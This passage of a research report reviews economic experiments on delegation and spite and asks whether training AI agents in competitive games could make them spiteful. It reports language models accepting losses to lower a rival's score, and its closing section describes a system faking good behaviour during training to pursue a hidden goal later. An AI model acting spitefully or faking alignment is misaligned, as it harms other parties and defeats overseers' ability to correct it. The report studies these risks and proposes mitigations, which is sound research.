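In two of the three versions, managers without a bonus produced more against an aggressive rival than against an ordinary one, and in the third they produced only half a unit less. As a result, the bonus lowered an owner's profit whatever the other owner did. With the same rival throughout, owners who were the only one in a pair to use the bonus earned 293 points on average, while pairs who did without it earned a little over 400 each, judging by their output.

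Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals and were punishing them. When managers played the same rival throughout, those whose rival had a bonus chose roughly what someone with α = −0.4 would choose. When neither manager had a bonus, they behaved as if α were about +0.2. A fixed α cannot describe both results, but a taste for revenge could.

The owners who used the bonus alone still earned more than their rivals, 293 to 272. If firms had copied the richer of the two, as in the imitation models, the aggressive contract might have spread even though it made its users poorer.

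Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, also let owners reward managers for their performance relative to the rival. Unlike a sales bonus, this reward depends on the rival's profit, so it amounts to a public, negative α. *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts* reports that such contracts made managers more aggressive only when the two firms had different types of contract. Output did not respond to the type or terms of the contracts in the way the theory predicts, and the paper suggests that the theory has neglected fairness.

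### Following instead of backing down

When actions are substitutes, a selfish player should respond to an increase in the other's action by lowering their own. Potters and Suetens ran an experiment that tests this more cleanly than a market does, because it held other features of the games equal. They put 110 students into fixed pairs for 30 paid rounds. Each player chose a number from 0 to 28, and the selfish equilibrium was 14 in every version. Depending on the version, a player's best reply rose or fell by 0.3 for each one-unit increase in the other's choice.

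On a scale where 0 is the selfish equilibrium and 1 is the choice that maximises joint earnings, pairs' cooperation averaged 0.20 with substitutes and 0.45 with complements. Whether the externality was positive or negative made no significant difference. Eleven pairs in each condition reached stable full cooperation, but this took an average of 14 rounds with substitutes and 7 with complements.

The other pairs differed more, averaging +0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes, where the average fell to −0.13 in the second half. The pairs playing with substitutes therefore did each other more harm than two selfish players would in equilibrium.

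That looks like spite, and Potters and Suetens reproduced it in a simulation by including players who sometimes maximise the gap between their own payoff and the other's. But mistakes could produce it too. If each player expects the other to cooperate fully and chooses the best reply to that, the pair scores −0.30. The uncooperative pairs scored −0.40 in the last round, when retaliation could no longer influence anyone.

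On average, when one player became more cooperative, the other did the same in the next round, even with strategic substitutes, where a selfish player would have done the opposite. Among the uncooperative pairs with substitutes, the response was close to zero, with no sign of the retreat that makes spite profitable.

Cooperation is not always harder with substitutes. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, used the same payoffs with 160 students, but each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. When a game ended, players moved to a new partner, and each played at least 20 games. Average choices were almost the same, at 19.1 with substitutes and 18.7 with complements.

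Players cooperated fully in nearly 30% of choices with substitutes and about 15% with complements. Mermer and colleagues attribute this difference to risk. A player who cooperates fully against an optimal defector gets 10.7 with substitutes but only 5.9 with complements. In short games with an uncertain end, players have to take that risk early, whereas in 30 rounds with one partner they can build trust gradually. The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), adds that the early advantage of substitutes does not last within a game, because players with complements are more likely to follow a cooperative partner.

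Players again followed each other in both conditions. When fully cooperative choices are left out, a player who raised their number by 1 could expect the other player's next number to be 0.58 higher with substitutes and 0.78 higher with complements.

Mermer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Embrey, Mengel and Peeters in which players chose a strategy for a whole repeated game and had to pay to change it. Full cooperation was more common with substitutes when changes were expensive, and so commitment was strong, but more common with complements when changes were cheap. Commitment can therefore help people cooperate in a game of substitutes, although these players committed to a plan, not a preference.

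These findings matter for the theory because the stable weight equals the slope of the opponent's reply. If opponents follow instead of backing down, that slope is positive, and a little kindness earns a higher material payoff than a little spite, even though the material payoffs are strategic substitutes. Repetition gives people an extra reason to follow, since they can reward or punish each other. But in the delegation experiment, managers barely backed down even when they faced a new rival for every decision.

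### Acts, weights and selection

The payoffs in Potters and Suetens' games are smooth enough to calculate which weights selection would favour if everyone could see each other's weights. The table compares the choices that people with those weights would make to the choices of the pairs who never reached stable full cooperation.

| | Stable α | Predicted cooperation | Observed, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
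| **Substitutes** | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| **Complements** | +0.43 | +0.29 | +0.24 |

The resemblance is not evidence that selection produced these weights. The students in both conditions came from the same pool, and they could not have evolved spite for one game and altruism for the other in under an hour. The difference must therefore come from how similar people respond to different incentives.

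Testing the evolutionary claim requires preferences that spread or disappear according to how much they earn. The simulations in this section select actions rather than preferences, and most of the experiments involve no selection. The Berlin experiment came closest to such a test, because owners could see what each contract earned and choose again. None of the owners who met a new rival each year and whose managers had four quarters to adjust chose the aggressive contract in the last five years.

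## Would training AI agents in such games make them spiteful?

AI developers can run agents through millions of games and keep whatever scores well, so selection could change AI agents much faster than it changed the Berlin owners' contracts. No study seems to have tested whether games of strategic substitution give AI agents spiteful goals. In the closest experiments, researchers have evolved agents' concern for each other in other games, trained agents to dominate opponents in Chicken, or measured what language models will give up to lower a rival's score.

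### What a spiteful AI system might do

Macé and colleagues fear that spite would make powerful AI systems more likely to fight than to settle their disputes. A spiteful system counts the other side's losses as gains, so it is less averse to fighting and values victory more.

Suppose two systems dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, each wins half the time and uses up 20, so each averages 30. Two selfish systems would accept any split that gives each at least 30. A system with α = −1/2 would accept no less than 43.3, because it counts half of whatever the other side gets as a loss to itself. If both systems have that weight, the range of splits they both prefer to fighting is a third as wide as it is for two selfish systems. If both have α = −1, they would accept only an equal split. A narrower range makes it easier for a system that has to guess the other's limits to demand too much.

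Spite doesn't always lead to more fighting, because the other side may give way. But a spiteful system might also harm others when there is nothing to dispute. And if the systems that do what people want are spiteful towards each other, they may fail to form alliances against the ones that don't.

Macé and colleagues focus on spite partly because agents tend to protect their preferences, so a developer who failed to give a system the right goals might still make it permanently less spiteful.

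### Four ways to acquire spite

Chicken-like games belong to the route called "spite as a commitment device". Other agents concede more to an agent they believe is spiteful, and training rewards that agent for those concessions.

Zero-sum games and tournaments can produce spite even if no agent concedes. When training keeps only the highest scorer, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores, so a desire to harm them is a direct proxy for reward. Small populations create the same pressure to maximize relative payoff.

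AI systems could also learn spite from people. Someone who demonstrates negotiation to a model may retaliate when it does no good, or treat the negotiation as zero-sum when it isn't. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimates that a third of its participants put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, though some of them may have been acting strategically.

Finally, a system may generalise badly from its training. Macé and colleagues imagine agents that cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the threat, and training never discourages a punishment that is far too harsh.

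Only the commitment route depends on strategic substitution. It works if opponents can detect spite and back down in response, and if training attributes the result to the agent's goals.

### Can agents tell who is spiteful?

Agents in training can't usually read each other's goals, but they may be able to infer them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) shows that a statistical method can reliably separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others, if the agent acts in several different groups. In the fishing game, for example, a fisher who works long hours may value fish highly or may want to hurt the neighbour. An observer could tell which by watching the same fisher on a lake with no other fishers, where spite makes no difference.

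Language models may attribute spite to people less often than humans do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B. When the story gave the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a wish.

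In a similar story about a doctor, Wu and Shi also examined the model's internal activity and found little sign of a hidden suspicion. Four 2026 Claude models, whose internal activity they couldn't examine, likewise rated the doctor's wish to do harm lower than people did. If models judge opponents as they judge characters in a story, spite won't deter them until they have some reason to suspect it, which a few damaging encounters could provide.

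### Do opponents back down?

AI agents can learn to be spiteful in Chicken. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models (Gemma 2, two billion parameters) on repeated games. Opponent shaping means acting to influence what another agent learns. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (2018), required an agent to know its opponent's learning rule, but the newer method only requires it to observe how the opponent's play changes.

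Two ordinary learners each updated after every 20-round episode, treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. In every run, they settled into one of the two pure equilibria, where one drove straight and the other swerved. Each averaged 2.00 across runs because either could end up in the better role.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one of the two with a shaper, which updated only after five episodes and so experienced the effects of several updates by its opponent. Before long the shaper hardly ever swerved, and its opponent had learned to yield. The shaper averaged 2.98 and the opponent 1.01. The result was nearly the same whether the opponent initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

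The experiment rewarded the shaper only for its own payoff, not for the opponent's losses, so its aggression did not require spite. The opponent also responded to the shaper's actions rather than to any knowledge of its goals.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they also tried rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to α = +1. This changed the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. The result is evidence that a weight on the other player's payoff can change who exploits whom, but they didn't try a negative weight or let selection determine the weight.

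### What training gives an agent credit for

The shaper's longer horizon matters because the benefit of spite comes from the opponent's reaction. If the training algorithm scores a spiteful fisher before the neighbour has cut back, the score includes only the loss from overworking. Ordinary gradient descent on one agent's reward, with the opponent held fixed, therefore does not reproduce selection in the types game. Training comes closer if opponents adjust within an episode, or if each of the agent's updates spans several of theirs.

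The answer therefore depends on the training method:

| Training method | What it compares | Likely effect of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, with each side learning from its own reward** | Actions against a current copy | Little pressure on α unless the copy reacts within the episode |
| **Self-play, keeping the version whose copies score best together** | Whole versions, each playing itself | Altruism |
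| **Population-based training** | Agents that meet others with different goals | Spite, if others detect it and adapt |
| **A language model graded on separate answers** | Answers to a prompt | None, since there is no opponent |

The second row follows from the earlier formula for assortment. A version that meets only its own copies has σ = 1, which gives a stable weight of +1 in the fishing game. Spiteful copies earn less when playing each other than selfish copies do, so a developer who compared their scores would reject the spiteful version.

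Language models have mostly learned in the way the last row describes. As Garcia Segura and colleagues note, the usual reinforcement-learning methods treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. Some of these methods score an answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question, as in a tournament, but one answer can't lower another's quality. The commitment route would start to matter for language models if developers trained them extensively against other agents that learn.

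### The closest experiment

Population-based training trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used it to evolve agents' goals directly. Each of the 50 agents had a policy network that chose its actions and a small reward network that added to its reward based on what all the players had recently earned or expected to earn. The policy learned from this combined reward, but evolution selected agents on what they earned from the game. In this report's terms, the combined reward is the subjective utility and the game reward is the material payoff.

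The agents played in groups of five. In Harvest, they gathered apples that grew back more slowly if too few were left nearby. In Cleanup, someone had to stop gathering apples and clean a water source, or no more apples would grow.

Wang and colleagues wanted altruistic agents, but expected from evolutionary theory that random matching with individual selection would not produce them. They therefore also tried two other methods. In one, they matched cooperative agents with each other. In the other, they gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total reward. They report that the shared networks overcame the social dilemmas in their games.

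The random-matching version is close to the model behind the claim about spite, and the agents even had a way to be spiteful. An agent could pay 1 point to tag another, who then lost 50. Anyone with a fixed α below −0.02 would think that worthwhile. In a population of 50, relative-payoff selection alone implies a weight of −1/49, or −0.0204, which is just past that threshold. (This ignores any other benefit of tagging, such as driving a rival away from the apples.)

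But the experiment wasn't designed to test the claim. Neither game was Chicken, and agents could see only a small area of the field around them and couldn't see the weights in each other's reward networks. If spite had evolved, it would have been hard to tell whether it deterred opponents or merely lowered their scores.

More recent work often chooses the agents' social preferences in advance. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, gives its agents altruism and a concern for fairness. Such experiments can show the effects of a preference, but not whether selection would have produced it.

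### Goals or habits?

An agent trained only on Chicken could learn to drive straight without learning to want anyone harmed. Gradient descent changes the network in whatever way raises the reward, and in a single game a habit is enough. Spite becomes more useful when one preference can guide an agent through many games, as *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues on the basis of complexity costs. This argument applies better to a general-purpose AI system than to one that plays a single game.

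It is still uncertain whether neural networks would learn such a preference. Macé and colleagues say they would be less inclined to continue this work if networks trained extensively in games of mixed interests did not form motives based on whether other agents get what they want.

With language-model agents, selection can also act on written goals. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a future in which agents' instruction files change as they work, and successful agents pass their files on. The paper calls this speculative, but cites 2026 reports of agents passing goals to later agents through a message board they had improvised. Opponents might find an instruction file easier to read than a neural network. If they could read it, spite written in it would satisfy the observability condition unusually well.

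Several experiments already simulate this kind of selection. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and more successful players replace less successful ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that cooperative strategies won in most conditions with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but predicts that better reasoning will help aggressive strategies more.

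*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who copy the model and attitude of more successful peers. One of its games involves a shared resource, like the lake. The paper compares collective attitudes with selfish ones, so it doesn't show how an openly spiteful attitude would have done.

A population can also change for reasons unrelated to success. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. But the models may have tended to rewrite strategies in one direction, regardless of which ones had succeeded. The market study therefore includes a neutral condition for comparison, and an experiment on spite would need one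 too.

### How language models play games of substitution

In Cournot markets, where firms compete by choosing quantities (as in the delegation examples), language models running the firms tend to do the opposite of what spite would lead them to do. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had models choose both output and investment. Together the models produced less than the equilibrium quantity, and prices sometimes reached 200% of the equilibrium level. Some of the smaller firms produced more than their equilibrium quantity, but larger ones produced less.

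Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, come closer to measuring α. Two Gemini agents each chose how much to produce, and each earned its own output times (15 − total output). Selfish agents would produce 5 each, and agents maximising their joint profit would produce 3.75 each. The Gemini agents began at 5 and reached 3.75 in the fifth round. Yao and colleagues calculate the weight on the other agent's profit that would explain each choice, and for both agents it rose from 0 to 1.

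They then made one agent's opponent raise its output to 5.625. The agent responded with 5, although its selfish best reply was 4.69. This lowered the agent's payoff by 0.1 and the opponent's by 1.76. A fixed weight of α = −0.11 would explain this one choice, but Yao and colleagues explain it as a penalty the agent places on unequal output.

The agent's later behaviour doesn't look like lasting spite. When the opponent cut its output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75, and in the last round it made its selfish best reply. An agent that punishes to restore cooperation would do the same. Instructions may also have mattered, since the prompt Yao and colleagues print for their other game tells agents to punish exploitation. When prompted to maximise profit in the current round only, agents moved to the selfish equilibrium.

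Models can also reason about commitment without being spiteful. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three models in charge of opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns, and GPT-5.2 never did. At middle levels of escalation, Claude's actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. GPT-5.2's restraint was so credible that it invited aggression. Schelling would call all of this brinkmanship, but a selfish player may have the same reasons for it as a spiteful one.

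Benchmarks that include Chicken don't necessarily show a player's motive either. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a one-shot Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a conflict cost of 6, and records aggression and concession. With the standard payoffs, a player prefers aggression against an aggressive opponent only if α is below −0.2. But a selfish player who expects the opponent to concede will also be aggressive, so the choice reveals little unless we know what the player expected.

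*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models on ordinary Chicken and on a version with a worse crash. This comparison is more useful because a worse crash gives selfish players more reason to swerve, while sufficiently spiteful ones still dare. But a model that isn't spiteful might also dare in both versions if it is confident its opponent will swerve.

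### Paying to lower a rival's score

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) measured spite most directly, in *neuralFOMO*. They told eight language models that they were in a 100-point evaluation alongside another model. Each model chose how many points both would get, then could change its choice after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and again after being told the other model's supposed choice. They ran 896 conversations for each set of options.

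One set is shown here, with the fixed α that would make each option the best:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | α that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 7 | Above −0.17 |
| **B** | 4 | 1 | −0.67 to −0.17 |
| **C** | 2 | −2 | −0.75 to −0.67 |
| **D** | −1 | −6 | Below −0.75 |

A selfish model would choose A, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which lowered their own scores by 1 point and their peer's by 6. Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate options to ones that penalised the peer heavily, even when this reduced its own score. With another set of options, Qwen3-30B gave up 4 points to lower the peer's score after the peer made an aggressive choice.

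These models behaved as if α were negative, but trying to win would also explain much of this behaviour. B is the option with the most points for a model trying to finish ahead, and the set-up encouraged that aim. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also interpret the same behaviour differently in different models. With one set of options, Mistral Small and Claude both kept choosing B, but the paper describes Mistral's choice as cooperative and Claude's ethical explanations as masking a competitive result.

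Their scoring adds to the difficulty, because they describe one of their three measures as putting oneself first, but by its formula the score rises when a model takes fewer points. They also used questionnaires about envy, and they admit that a model may report emotions it doesn't have. The peer's choices were hypothetical, so spite could not make anyone back down. The experiment gives some evidence that models released by 2025 would accept a loss to harm a rival in a contest, but it doesn't show where that willingness came from.

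### Choosing goals for an AI delegate

People may make AI agents spiteful on purpose. Anyone who lets an agent bargain or trade for them faces the same choice as the firm owners who hired managers, and can write the agent's goal into its prompt. Yao and colleagues report that most language models can follow an instruction to play the best response for a stated utility function, so a user could ask for a particular α.

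Their Cournot game shows the temptation. It is the quadratic game with m = 15 and k = −1, so the stable weight is −1/3. If the agents see each other's instructions and play the resulting equilibrium, their users earn:

| Instructions | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| **Both selfish** | 5, 5 | 25, 25 |
| **One spiteful (α = −1/3), one selfish** | 6, 4.5 | 27, 20.25 |
| **Both spiteful (α = −1/3)** | 5.63, 5.63 | 21.1, 21.1 |
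| **Both maximise joint profit** | 3.75, 3.75 | 28.1, 28.1 |

Each user earns more with a spiteful agent, whichever of the first two goals the other user chooses, so both end up with 21.1 instead of 25. The Gemini agents reached the last row by themselves, so a user who insisted on spite could also lose the benefits of cooperation.

Spite is only one way to bias a delegate. *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025) models firms that rely on algorithms that may misjudge demand, where each firm's bias is its best reply to the others' biases. The algorithms overestimate how well advertising works. In price competition, they also underestimate how many customers a higher price drives away, so the firms set prices too high. The biased firms all earn more than in the ordinary Nash equilibrium with strategic complements, and less with substitutes. Sales contracts and spite affected profits in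 the same way in the earlier delegation models, but in this model nobody cares about a rival's profit.

Even an algorithm's learning speed can serve as a commitment. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how quickly their pricing algorithms adjust. With substitutes, a faster algorithm slows its rival's progress towards equilibrium, which leaves more time to exploit the rival. It speeds the rival up with complements, where moderate learning speeds can be an equilibrium.

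An AI delegate commits its user less if the user can easily change it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying an algorithm is itself a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegating to autonomous agents stopped participants from changing course mid-game. In some experiments, this helped people cooperate, while other research has linked delegation to selfishness and cheating. But a user who can rewrite a prompt in seconds is less committed than an owner with a signed contract, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to back down.

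Users may also misreport their interests to their agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) discusses a result by Kolumbus and Nisan that people can gain by doing this with a learning agent that acts for them. Misreporting has the same effect as hiring a manager whose preferences differ from one's own, even if the developer built the agent to serve its user faithfully. An agent could therefore act on spiteful goals without having acquired any in training.

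### What developers could change

Macé and colleagues propose that developers give agents some reward for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses, and select models on absolute instead of relative performance. Developers could also replace zero-sum games in the training material, remove environments with strategic substitution, filter spiteful examples out of human data, and tell the people who demonstrate behaviour how to act in conflicts.

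The two proposals about competition address different problems. Absolute scoring reduces the reward for harming others, but it doesn't remove the commitment advantage, because a rare spiteful fisher also earns more in absolute terms. Removing games of substitution would eliminate that advantage but not the pressure from tournaments.

Removing games with strategic substitution from training would also be drastic, because shared resources, public goods and markets in which firms choose quantities often involve substitution, and an agent may need to learn to handle them. Macé and colleagues recognise that developers will want evidence that such measures don't make their systems much less capable. The economic models suggest two milder options. Developers could add enough games with complements to offset the pressure towards spite, or they could keep agents from recognising each other and observing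 each other's goals, which would weaken the advantage of a spiteful reputation.

A less spiteful system might be easier to exploit, because rivals who know that it won't accept losses just to hurt them may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know what determines the system's preferences, or may already have committed themselves. But if rivals seldom notice or respond to spite, a spiteful system would also win few concessions. The two effects could still differ in size, since agents that meet thousands of times in training may learn more about each other than strangers do after deployment. On balance, Macé and colleagues think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

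They are less sure that a developer could influence the goals of a system that turns out to want the wrong things. In one scenario, a system acquires rough motives early in training, and these later develop into a stable goal. By then it understands the training process, so it behaves well to get through training and pursue that goal afterwards. Removing Chicken-like games would help only if developers could predict which early motives the games create and how those motives shape the final goal.

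In the other scenario, the early history hardly matters, and the result depends on what the training objective rewards and which solutions are easiest for the network to learn. A less competitive objective could then reduce spite if the system acquires goals close to what the objective rewards. It would not help if training favoured systems that only pretend to have such goals.
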